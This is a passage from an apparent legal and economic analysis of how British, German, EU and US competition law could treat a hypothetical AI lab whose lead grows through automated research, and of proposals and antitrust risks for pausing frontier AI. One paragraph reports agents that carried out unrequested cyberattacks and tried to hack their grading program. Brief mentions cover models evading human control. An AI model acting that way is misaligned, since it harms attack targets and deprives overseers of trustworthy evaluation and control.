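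The case of BAA, the airport company, shows how far this can go. BAA owned Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted, which together handled about nine in ten air passengers in south-east England, and it was similarly dominant in Scotland. The government had created this position by privatising the airports as a single company in 1987. In 2009 the Competition Commission, which then ran these investigations, decided that the airports would compete if they had different owners. Although BAA had committed no offence and was not fined, the Commission ordered it to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow.

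Lab A could face the same kind of investigation once its lead had visibly weakened competition in Britain. Lab A could not defend itself by showing that the lead came from better research. It could raise that point when the authority chooses a remedy, because the authority may then take account of benefits to customers that the remedy would destroy. This argument would be stronger for Lab A than for BAA, because Lab A's customers gain from its research, whereas BAA could hardly claim that common ownership had improved its runways.

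The law is harder to apply to a model that Lab A uses only in-house, because it covers markets for goods and services and nobody buys that model. But the authority could investigate the market for models that are on sale, and treat the in-house model as one reason why rivals can't compete in it. This power is probably the most flexible of the European ones for a case like Lab A's, though no British authority has used it in this way.

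### Strategic market status

Since January 2025 the UK authority has also been able to give a large technology company strategic market status in a particular digital activity. The company must have more than £25 billion of worldwide revenue or £1 billion of UK revenue. The authority must also find that it has "substantial, entrenched market power" and "a position of strategic significance", according to Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action*. The authority has to assess market power at least five years ahead, and a designation lasts five years.

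Designation alone requires nothing of the company. The authority can then write rules for the company, called conduct requirements, to secure fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. If the authority finds that something about the activity harms competition, it can also make the broader orders available after a market investigation, including an order to sell assets.

Macfarlanes' *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google* reports that the CMA designated both companies as having strategic market status in October 2025. Google, a leading AI developer, therefore already has this status, but for search and not for its models. The CMA included the AI answers that Google shows in search results. It left out the Gemini assistant, but said it would keep that decision under review because it was uncertain how the market was developing.

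The first orders about AI followed in 2026. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on June 3, makes Google give publishers effective control over how it uses their search content in generative AI and explain that use clearly. The CMA is monitoring AI in Google's search service and may take further action. The requirement may help publishers bargain with Google, but it doesn't apply to the research that makes Google's models better.

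A lab that sold enough in Britain could be designated for its chatbot or for the models it rents to businesses. The hardest part of designating it would be the five-year forecast. When Google's position on the leading tests can change in one release, as it did in September 2026, the authority would struggle to show that anyone's power was entrenched. The forecast would be much easier if Lab A's lead had kept growing for a long time.

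The Act's wording could cover models used in-house. A digital activity includes providing a service over the internet and anything a company does to provide one. Automated research that improves Lab A's chatbot arguably fits that description. But Lab A would still need market power in the activity, and it has none over a model it doesn't offer to anyone. The better approach would be to designate the chatbot and then ask whether an order about the research would be a proportionate way to deal with Lab A's power over chatbot users.

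### Section 32f in Germany

Germany gave its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, a similar power in November 2023. Under section 32f of the competition act, the authority can intervene after a sector inquiry if it finds a significant and continuing malfunction of competition in a market of at least national importance, and its ordinary powers probably won't be enough. The malfunction must have lasted three years or kept recurring, and there must be no sign that it is likely to end within the next two years. The law's examples of a malfunction include one company's power over supply, so the authority doesn't need to show abuse.

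If Lab A became dominant at the end of its second year, the authority could meet the three-year test at the end of the fifth year. It could then order Lab A to give others access to data or interfaces, change its contracts, or separate parts of its organisation. The authority can force a sale only as a last resort, and only against dominant companies and a few technology groups that it has already designated under another section.

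The German law also gives the company some financial protection. An auditor values the assets before a forced sale, and the company doesn't have to sell for less than half that value. If the price is below the valuation, the company receives an extra payment equal to half the difference. For example, if the auditor values a business at €10 billion and it sells for €6 billion, the company receives another €2 billion, which halves its loss to €2 billion. This partly answers the objection about incentives, but only for assets that an auditor can value, and a research system whose main product is the next version of itself would be very hard to value.

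As in Britain, the malfunction has to be in a market, so a model used only inside Lab A would matter through its effects on the models Lab A sells. The authority opened its first section 32f case in 2025. It concerns wholesale fuel, which changes much less from year to year than AI models do.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) instead sets rules that apply automatically once the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper. The Act lists ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but generative AI is not one of them. A chatbot might count as a search engine, or as a virtual assistant if it gives access to other services, and a business that rents out models might count as a cloud service. None of these categories would cover a lab's research itself.

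A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if its corporate group has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue or a market value of at least €75 billion, and it offers its service in at least three member states. The service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU for three years. The Commission can also investigate a company that falls short of these figures and designate it as a gatekeeper. In November 2025 it opened such investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which many AI developers depend on.

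Gatekeepers must let users switch services easily and give business customers access to the data they generate, among other duties. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for violations, and can order a break-up only after repeated ones. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do for rival AI services, including which Android features it must open to them and whether chatbot providers can obtain Google's search data. Such orders could help Lab B if it needed access to phones or search data, but not if its problem was slower research.

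The Commission can designate a company that does not yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably have one in the near future. None of the other laws expressly allows action before entrenchment. Lab A, whose lead grows every month, is a plausible candidate for designation.

But the company must already offer a listed service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission can then apply only some of the ordinary duties, such as those on switching and data access, and only as far as necessary to stop the company from becoming entrenched by unfair means, whereas Lab A is becoming entrenched by research. If Lab A also kept its strongest model in-house, that model would have no users for the Commission to count.

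## The view that regulation or agreed limits should replace competition

The British, German and EU laws aim to restore competition. Some writers think this will fail in AI whatever the authorities do, and would regulate the winner instead. Others think competition is dangerous because it pushes labs to move too fast. They want the leading labs to agree to slow down, which competition law normally forbids.

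### Regulating what an AI is told to pursue

Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, expects four assumptions behind antitrust law to fail within years or decades. One concerns information. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could learn what millions of people know about their own wants, but that market prices convey this knowledge without anyone collecting it. Crane thinks AI systems will predict people's wants better than prices can, and may begin to shape those wants.

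Antitrust law also assumes that companies need competition to give them the right incentives, because managers' motives are hidden and too varied to regulate directly. Crane thinks AI reverses this. People have to state an AI system's objective, so a regulator could read it, but nobody can follow the steps the system takes to pursue it.

The remaining assumptions are that a market has room for several independent firms, and that courts can catch firms that collude or exclude rivals. Crane expects technologies that scale almost without limit to produce a few giant companies that have better tools for getting around the rules than enforcers have for applying them.

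Crane compares telling a company to stop growing through superior technology to telling an elephant to stop growing. To stop Lab A from growing this way, a court would have to order it to do worse research. Crane expects merger control to last longest. A purchase is a separate event, which an authority can block without touching the buyer's technology.

Crane thinks governments will first try to preserve competition under the present laws. They might then try to create rivalry between the divisions of a single giant company, but he expects the forces that ended competition between companies to end this rivalry too. Because traditional price controls based on a company's costs would suit these companies poorly, he suggests instead regulating the goals given to their AI systems, for example by requiring the systems to maximize social welfare and share the gains among the people the company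 affects.

Suppose 12 million people would use Lab A's model if it were free, each $1 increase in price reduces that number by a million, and each user costs $2 to serve. A pricing system set to maximize profit would charge $7 and serve 5 million people. One set to maximize the combined gain to users and the company would charge $2 and serve 10 million, but that price would leave nothing to pay for research. The regulator would then have to decide how much research the price should cover, which brings back the dispute over costs that Crane hoped to avoid.

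A more serious objection is that developers can't simply write down a modern model's goals. They train it on text and reward it for completing tasks, and it may learn something they did not intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a large group of OpenAI's agents that carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. A regulator who had read the agents' instructions would not have predicted this.

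### Utility rules and public options

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would regulate sooner and with older tools. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a few companies control much of what applications depend on. They think this structure is stable enough to regulate, even though models change quickly. They prefer rules made in advance to lawsuits afterwards, because waiting gives companies time to gain political as well as economic power.

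Supporters of this view take many of their tools from the law of networks and utilities. A regulator could set a company's prices, require it to serve all customers on equal terms, or require its systems to work with those of other companies. A rule on equal terms would stop Lab A from refusing its best model to a drug company because the two had competing products. The rule would apply even if Lab A's dominance came entirely from research.

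They also propose public options, government-run services that compete with private ones. Goldstein and Salib object that a public lab would have to bid for the same scarce engineers and chips. This objection is strongest if the government tries to build a leading model. A public computing centre would be easier to run and could rent chips to Lab B, but Lab A's agents would still get more research out of each chip than Lab B's.

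Price regulation might even speed up Lab A's research. Regulators often let a utility recover its costs and earn a set return on its capital. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this encourages a company to buy too much equipment if the permitted return is higher than its cost of raising money. Suppose Lab A can raise money at 8% and the regulator allows it 10%. Another $10 billion of chips would add $200 million a year to its permitted profit, whether or not customers needed them. A power company that buys too many generators only wastes money, but Lab A could use its spare chips for experiments and get further ahead of its rivals.

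### Whether close rivalry is dangerous

The case for slowing down rests on a different problem. All the labs might be safer if each took more care, but a lab that does so alone loses ground to the others. Amanda Askell and colleagues described this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Felstead (2026) quotes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months, but no lab did.

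Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The lab that finishes first wins everything. Each lab decides what share of the full precautions to take, and that share is also the chance that its system turns out safe. If the labs know one another's positions, the leader can afford to take a share of

*s* = *L* / (*T* × *e*),

up to a maximum of 1. Here *L* is its lead in months, *T* is the number of months that full precautions take, and *e* measures how much each lab dislikes the other's success, from 0 if it is as good as its own to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster.

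Suppose full precautions take six months and *e* is 0.5. Lab A can take all of them if it leads by three months, but only a third if it leads by one. If it spent the full six months on precautions with a one-month lead, Lab B could spend just under five and finish first. Lab B would prefer this, because it would have about a five-in-six chance of winning safely, and it values a safe win for Lab A only half as much as its own. In this model, a remedy that cut Lab A's lead from three months to one would make a disaster more likely.

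The model assumes that the leader cares about avoiding disaster and will use its lead to take precautions. A real Lab A might use it to develop new products instead, and customers who thought the lab careless would have no alternative. In the formula, trust can also make up for a shorter lead. If *e* fell to one sixth, Lab A could take full precautions with a lead of just one month.

Evidence on how real labs respond to rivalry is mostly indirect. Schnabel and Crane argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) that pressure to release models cuts the time available for safeguards. Amodei agrees that commercial pressure makes the risks more acute, but he says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also spread safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he says, other companies become more interested in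 adopting it. He adds that this works better for a company in the lead, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. As a chief executive, Amodei has an interest in both safety and winning, so his account is weak evidence about which effect is larger.

### The proposals to slow down

In his first essay, published in September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown what a more capable group might do. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could now greatly reduce the risk.

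Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between labs are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

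*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that a commercial race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Trent (2026) wrote more bluntly in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat".

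At the end of September, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader rule on the pace of progress.

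### Why an agreement may be illegal

An agreement to slow down would involve at least two independent companies, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act would apply. Felstead argues that courts might condemn a pause outright, as they do cartels, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others stop work on similar models until someone finds a solution. If each lab decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. A binding agreement with inspections and penalties is the most likely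 to hold, but also gives a plaintiff the clearest evidence.

The labs could not count on safety as a defence, even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits of a pause. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was too dangerous for the profession. A court might treat catastrophic risk differently, but Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages could deter a lab whatever the court eventually decided. Government encouragement would not protect the labs either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval did not give oil companies immunity for fixing prices.

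In European law, Article 101 expressly lists agreements that limit "technical development" among its examples of unlawful conduct. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A pause agreed between AI labs would have a better purpose, and Article 101 allows agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm. But the labs would have to prove that the restriction was indispensable and left enough competition. An exemption passed by the US Congress would not protect them in Europe.

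Agreeing on common safety standards carries less antitrust risk for labs than agreeing to slow down. Herbert Hovenkamp argued in *Standards Ownership and Competition Policy* (2007) that antitrust courts lack the expertise to judge the quality of a technical standard and should ask whether the standard harms competition. Under that approach, labs could probably agree to have outsiders test every new model. The agreement would be riskier if the test required equipment that only one of them owned.

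Market leaders have misused safety standards before. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving a plastic alternative. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying and upheld a verdict for the plastic conduit's maker.

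### The Schiff–Banks bill

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), which would remove much of this risk in the United States. It would exempt agreements to delay or limit the development, training, use or release of AI, as well as exchanges of information about security risks. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the bill covers much more than that.

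It covers risks including weapons development, loss of human control over an AI system, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause such harms. The labs would have to notify the Justice Department before beginning a slowdown but would not need its approval. If sued, the labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no substantial part of what they did had any other purpose.

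This last condition could make the exemption hard to use. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was describing an effect of pacing, but a plaintiff would quote the line as evidence of pacing's purpose. It would be much more damaging if Lab A's managers had written a memo welcoming a pause because it would keep Lab B behind.

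Other parts of the bill favour the labs. It says that the exemption does not permit price-fixing, monopolization or boycotts, but this restriction covers only information sharing, not agreed slowdowns. The bill sets no time limit on a slowdown. The Justice Department would keep each notice confidential, so a smaller lab might not learn what its rivals had agreed. Once the labs had proved their purpose, the department could stop them only by showing that the agreement was likely to increase security risks overall, not by showing that it harmed competition.

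Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered in the House in June, was narrower than the July bill. It exempted exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, while the July bill also exempts the agreement to delay. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

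Crane supports the July bill, even though he expects antitrust law to become obsolete. He and Schnabel argue in their article that, in the meantime, the law should not deter legitimate security work. Hanley and Rao (2026) think the labs want more than that. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the demand for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks that labs could use until Washington provides real leadership.

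Most antitrust experts informally surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to explain what current law allows. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 without replacing them, and began asking for views on new ones in February 2026. The agencies could also tell labs in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. This would be quicker than legislation and easier to withdraw, but it would not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing.

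### Whether a slowdown would limit the leader

The effect on Lab A's lead depends on what the labs agree to limit. Suppose they adopt a limit at the end of the first year in the original example, when Lab A is ahead by 15 months of work at the old pace and moving twice as fast as Lab B. The table shows the lead one year later.

| Limit | Lead a year later |
|---|---|
| None | 27 months |
| Both labs delay releases but continue their research | 27 months |
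| Both labs work at half their present speed | 21 months |
| Both labs stop development | 15 months |
| Neither lab may go faster than the old pace | 15 months |
| Lab A stays at its present level and Lab B may catch up to it | 3 months |

Delaying releases would probably be worse for Lab B than the table suggests, because Lab B would have to wait longer to learn from Lab A's models. Halving both labs' speeds narrows the gap in ability but can prolong Lab A's market power. If the limit stayed in force, Lab B would need 42 months to match the level Lab A had reached by the end of the year, compared with 27 months if neither lab had slowed down.

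A complete stop would preserve Lab A's lead. Lab A could keep selling the best model without spending money on the next one, and its customers would lose the improvements that competition would have brought. Only a ceiling would reduce the lead, because it would hold Lab A at one level while Lab B caught up. Lab B could also copy the safety measures Lab A had developed at that level. But with the two labs close together, the race that worried Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman could resume as soon as the ceiling was lifted.

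Lab A would therefore be more willing to accept a stop than a ceiling, and no agreement works without its consent. But a stop would not bind labs outside the agreement. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the closed models on public tests in early December 2026, so it could catch up if only American labs stopped for six months. That possibility gives American labs a reason to refuse a stop or end it early.

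Amodei's speed limit on full recursive self-improvement would in principle affect the leader first, since the leader is likely to reach that point first. But Anthropic said in September that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of its research, so a limit that began only at full autonomy would not yet have slowed the company. A limit that began at a lower level of autonomy could restrict Lab A while leaving Lab B free to catch up.

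Congress could impose such a limit without Lab A's agreement. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because labs that obey a binding law are not conspiring with one another. But he thinks it is the least likely solution in the near term. The law would have to cover models that Lab A uses only in-house, and someone would have to check what those models were doing. For this reason, Amodei considers evaluators inside the labs the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

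## Proving dominance that is held inside a laboratory

Part of the disagreement over Lab A is factual. Goldstein and Salib expect a lead in AI to be short, while supporters of no-fault liability think some leads last for years. An authority that wanted to intervene would have to show that Lab A's lead exists, will probably last and harms someone. Much of the evidence would be in records that only Lab A has.

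### Which products compete with Lab A's

The authority would normally begin by defining the relevant market. Jacobson, who traces market definition through the US merger guidelines from 1968 to 2023, notes that this step often decides the case. Lab A, for example, might have 80% of sales of leading models but only 10% of sales of all software that helps people write and program.

Under the usual test, an economist imagines that one company sells every product in a proposed market, and asks whether that company could profitably make a lasting price increase of 5% to 10%. If too many buyers would switch to something else, the proposed market is too narrow. The economist then adds the closest substitute and repeats the test.

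Suppose models like Lab A's sell for $10 per unit of use and cost $4 to run. A company that sells 1,000 units makes $6,000. If it raises the price by 5%, to $10.50, it makes $6.50 on each unit and needs to sell only about 923 to earn the same. If the rise would drive away less than about 7.7% of sales, these models are a market of their own.

Card records give some evidence of how readily people switch between AI services. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied the payments of 174 million American consumers. About 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, and each provider kept only 20% to 45% of its customers from one year to the next. Egan and colleagues conclude that buyers are very sensitive to price and increasingly see the services as close substitutes.

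On this evidence, one lab's chatbot would probably not be a separate market today. But this conclusion holds only if there is no "substantial increase" in quality differences, and Lab A's lead would be such an increase. The data also cover consumer subscriptions, not what a bank or a drug company pays.

The price test is harder to use when products change every month. If Lab A raises its price in March and a rival releases a new model in April, nobody can easily tell which event drove customers away. Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major releases. According to the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024), the test is difficult to apply in highly innovative industries, and in most cases it only helps to interpret other evidence.

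Authorities can also ask how buyers would react to a small drop in quality. According to ProMarket, the 2023 US merger guidelines widened the price test to include any other worsening of terms. In its Android case, the European Commission asked whether phone makers, users and app developers would leave Android's app stores if the stores became slightly worse. An EU court accepted this test in 2022 without requiring an exact measure of quality. An authority could ask whether Lab A's customers would leave if the company postponed its next model by three months. If they would stay, rivals' models already on sale put little pressure on Lab A.

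The price test can also miss a monopoly that already exists. In the earlier pricing example, Lab A earns its highest profit, $25 million, by charging $7. A further 5% rise would cut the profit to about $24.9 million. An economist who tested only the current price would conclude that customers have good substitutes, but the rise is unprofitable because Lab A already charges its most profitable price.

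Lawyers call this mistake the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 American case about wrapping materials. The Commission can avoid it by starting from the price that stronger competition would have produced, but that price would be largely guesswork for a model that no competitor can match.

The market's breadth also depends on the customer. The International Center for Law and Economics told the Justice Department in 2024 that AI is many different products, some of which compete with products that use no AI. A small business might replace an AI bookkeeping tool with ordinary accounting software, but a drug company that needs the best model for chemistry may have no alternative.

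The Commission can treat such customers as a separate market if the seller can identify them and offer them different terms, if they are unlikely to buy from other customers instead, and if the difference in terms lasts. Lab A would know who its customers were and could forbid resale. Such a narrow market looks like the authority's best choice, but the authority would have to prove that the monopoly still existed at the time of trial. The FTC failed to prove this against Meta in 2025.

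### Research that nobody buys

Lab A does not sell its strongest model or its automated research, so it is unclear whether either belongs to a market. The American case *Alcoa* gives some support for counting them. Alcoa sold part of its aluminium ingot and made the rest into cable, sheet and other goods. Its share was about 33% if the court counted recycled metal but not the ingot Alcoa used itself, about 64% if it counted both, and more than 90% if it counted Alcoa's own use but not recycled metal.

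Judge Hand chose the highest figure. He thought 90% was enough for a monopoly, 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly too low. He counted the ingot Alcoa used itself because the goods Alcoa made from it reduced the demand for ingot on the open market.

A court could try the same calculation for AI. Suppose Lab A's models do 60 units of work, half for customers and half for its own researchers, while other labs sell 40 units. Lab A has 43% of sales, but its share rises to 60% if the court counts Lab A's internal work. But the other labs use their own models too, and if they do another 20 units internally, Lab A's share is 50%.

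The comparison with aluminium is imperfect because Alcoa's customers could buy the same ingot that its own factories used, whereas nobody can buy Lab A's in-house model. Hand's reasoning works better for routine coding, for which Lab A might otherwise have paid to use another lab's model, than for research that only the in-house model can do. European practice is less favourable to counting internal use, since the Commission usually bases market shares on sales outside the corporate group. In research-intensive industries, however, it may also consider research spending.

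A finished model that Lab A plans to release is easier to include. The Commission can count a product under development if it knows enough to tell what the product will compete with. When General Electric bought Alstom's turbine business, the Commission put a gas turbine that Alstom was still developing in the same market as turbines already on sale.

Work on training methods is further from any product. For early research, the Commission has grouped companies trying to make discoveries in the same area into what it calls innovation spaces. It did this when Dow and DuPont merged, because both had the staff and laboratories to discover new pesticides. The notice allows the same approach to a company's behaviour, so the Commission could in principle apply it to Lab A's research. But the Commission would have to prove dominance in an Article 102 case against Lab A, which it does not have to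 do to block a merger. Research budgets and staff numbers would also be a poor measure of the share of a lab whose agents had become twice as productive.

The 2023 US guidelines similarly let the agencies define a market around the products that research would lead to if it succeeded, even if those products do not exist yet. Brown (2026) reported in January, in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, that the FTC was using them to assess AI deals. In *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, Shapiro (2024) welcomes their greater emphasis on innovation but warns that giving the price test a smaller role may weaken enforcement. The guidelines do not bind judges and were written for mergers, so they would give only indirect support to a monopolization case.

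As in a British market investigation, an authority would probably do better to define the market as models on sale and use the in-house model as evidence of Lab A's power in it. Lab A's research can harm customers only through that market, by letting the company charge more, offer less or outlast its competitors.

### What the public figures would show

The International Competition Network's *Topics on Assessment of Dominance in Digital Markets* (2024), a discussion paper from a group of competition agencies, treats market shares as indirect proof of market power, to be considered alongside barriers to entry and expansion. In AI, these shares are hard to calculate. *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) considers revenue, downloads, web traffic and the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). No single measure covers the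 whole market because people use models in such different ways, and the measures are difficult to combine.

Whether a court measures market share by revenue or by tokens can decide a case. Suppose Lab A processes 10 trillion tokens at $10 per million, Lab B processes 30 trillion at $2, and companies that run open-weight models process 60 trillion at 50 cents. Lab A has 53% of the revenue but only 10% of the tokens. EU law presumes that a company with more than 50% of a market is dominant, so Lab A would want the court to count tokens.

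Thomas argues that when an authority cannot calculate market shares properly, defining the market, measuring shares and judging market power become a single analysis of competition. He wants more research to support that analysis, especially surveys. The authority could then proceed without an exact share, but it would have to persuade a judge with evidence more open to dispute.

Tests of ability not only miss unreleased models but also cannot show whether a higher score is worth paying for.

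The technology trade association CCIA (2026) cites sharply falling prices and frequent changes of leader as signs of a competitive market. The changes of leader are good evidence that no lab was dominant in 2026. Falling prices are weaker evidence, because costs are falling too. If Lab A's cost per customer fell from $4 to $1 and its price from $5 to $3, customers would pay 40% less while Lab A's margin rose from 20% to 67%.

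How Lab A chose its price would be more informative. The court in *Microsoft* noted that Microsoft had set the price of Windows without considering its rivals' prices, which a company without a monopoly could not have done. Only Lab A's internal documents could show whether it did the same.

### What the internal records would add

The most useful record might be the date Lab A finished each model. Comparing those dates with Lab B's would show the real lead, and comparing them with Lab A's release dates would show how much pressure Lab A felt to sell its best work. A company that fears losing customers has a strong reason to release a better model quickly. If Lab A held one back for a year and lost no customers, it probably had market power, and its customers spent that year with a worse product than they could have had. Lab A might have another explanation for the delay, such as safety testing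 or a shortage of chips to serve customers, and its records should show which is true.

Other records would show how Lab A divided its computing power between customers and research, how many experiments it ran and how long it took to reach each level on its own tests. But labs have no standard way to measure research speed. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the work that Claude leads came from the company's own categories, and another lab could use different ones and get a very different number.

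*Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard of six indicators instead of a single measure. Aoki works at Japan's competition authority. The table uses the indicators to organise this evidence for Lab A.

| Indicator | Public evidence | What internal records would add |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Prices and reported revenue | Profit on each model, and how managers set its price |
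| Entry and scaling | New labs and their funding | Lab A's forecasts of when others will catch up |
| Innovation | Releases and test scores | Unreleased models and the speed of research |
| Market mobility | Changes of rank among the labs | The ranking with unreleased models included |
| Switching | Card data and surveys | Customers lost after a price rise or a rival's release |
| Access to strategic inputs | Announced contracts for chips | Chips in use for research, and exclusive terms |

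Aoki would let the weights on the indicators differ between technologies and over time. This makes sense for AI, where access to chips may matter a lot one year and less the next, but Lab A's lawyers could challenge the authority's choice of weights. Suppose an authority scores Lab A at 8 out of 10 for concern about innovation and 2 on every other indicator. With equal weights the average is 3, but if innovation counts for half it is 5. The dashboard would therefore be more useful for deciding when to investigate than for proving dominance in court.

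In *Dominance in Motion*, Padilla suggests a test of how hard a leader has to work to stay ahead. An authority would compare the share of revenue the leader spends on research with the share it spent while it was still competing for the lead. If the current share is at least 90% of the earlier one, competition is probably still putting pressure on the company. If it stays below 75% of the earlier share for three years, the company would have to explain why.

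Lab A could easily pass this test, for example if it spent 60% of its revenue on research both before it took the lead ($6 billion of $10 billion) and afterwards ($36 billion of $60 billion). But it might be spending the money to get further ahead, not because it fears a rival. Padilla allows for this by also asking whether challengers have the staff, data, computing power and money to threaten the leader. A larger difficulty is that he wants five to ten years of figures, and Lab A has led for only two.

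His advice to read project accounts, records of computing use and board papers would still help. If Lab A's board raised the research budget because Lab B had announced a breakthrough, Lab A evidently took Lab B seriously.

### How an authority could get the records

Competition authorities can demand confidential records without first proving that a company broke the law. The table lists the main powers.

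| Power | When the authority can use it | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Section 6(b) of the US FTC Act | For a study, even if it suspects no violation | Written reports and answers |
| US civil investigative demand | To investigate a possible violation | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony |
| European Commission information request | When it needs the information for an investigation | Documents and answers, with fines of up to 1% of turnover for misleading ones |
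| European Commission sector inquiry | When there are signs that competition in a sector may not be working | Information from companies across the sector |
| UK digital markets law (2024) | For a company with strategic market status or under investigation for it | Information, and tests or demonstrations |

In the United States, Section 6(b) is the best tool for investigating Lab A, because Lab A has done nothing that looks like a violation. The FTC used it for a year-long study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs. Lab A could more easily challenge a civil investigative demand, by arguing that faster research cannot be an offence. But judges usually give investigators a lot of freedom at this stage, and the Justice Department could say that it was checking the lab's contracts.

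In Europe, a sector inquiry would let the Commission question all the leading labs without accusing any of them. It would need answers from all of them to establish who leads, because Lab A's records don't cover Lab B's unreleased models. The Commission sometimes reconstructs a whole market from companies' answers, and finds that this works best when there are few suppliers, as in AI. It must make the purpose of its questions clear. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the EU's top court annulled a long request to a cement company because the Commission had not explained well enough what it suspected.

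The British power to order a test could be especially valuable, because the CMA could have Lab A give the same research tasks to its in-house model and to the best model on sale, and compare the results. The CMA would need skilled staff to design the tasks and make sure that Lab A did not hold its model back. METR could estimate Anthropic's speed only roughly, even with the company's cooperation.

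AI safety laws already require some reports about internal use. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its strictest rules to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades human control. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

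These summaries could alert an authority to a powerful unreleased model, but they are exempt from California's public records law and cover the risk of catastrophe, not the pace of research. Lab A could double its pace, judge that risk to be low and report nothing about its lead. SB 53 requires more detailed reports on individual models only when a developer releases a model to others.

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Its rules for general-purpose models are not meant to cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lab A would say its research model fits this description, but the Commission could answer that the research is essential to Lab A's next product.

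### Separating research from contracts and capital

If Lab A also had exclusive contracts for chips, an expert would have to work out how much of its lead came from those contracts. The rest might come from automated research or from money that investors were free to provide.

An expert could estimate how much each cause contributed to Lab A's speed. Suppose Lab A's pace doubled while its research computing grew by 50%, and half of the extra chips came from unlawful exclusive contracts. If pace rises with the square root of computing power, the extra chips explain a factor of about 1.22, which is about 1.10 from the contracts multiplied by 1.12 from lawful investment. That leaves a factor of 1.63 for automated research and anything else the expert has not measured.

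If pace is instead proportional to computing power, the chips explain a factor of 1.5. The contracts' share rises to 1.2 and the remainder falls to 1.33. Each side could hire an expert who prefers the assumption that helps its case.

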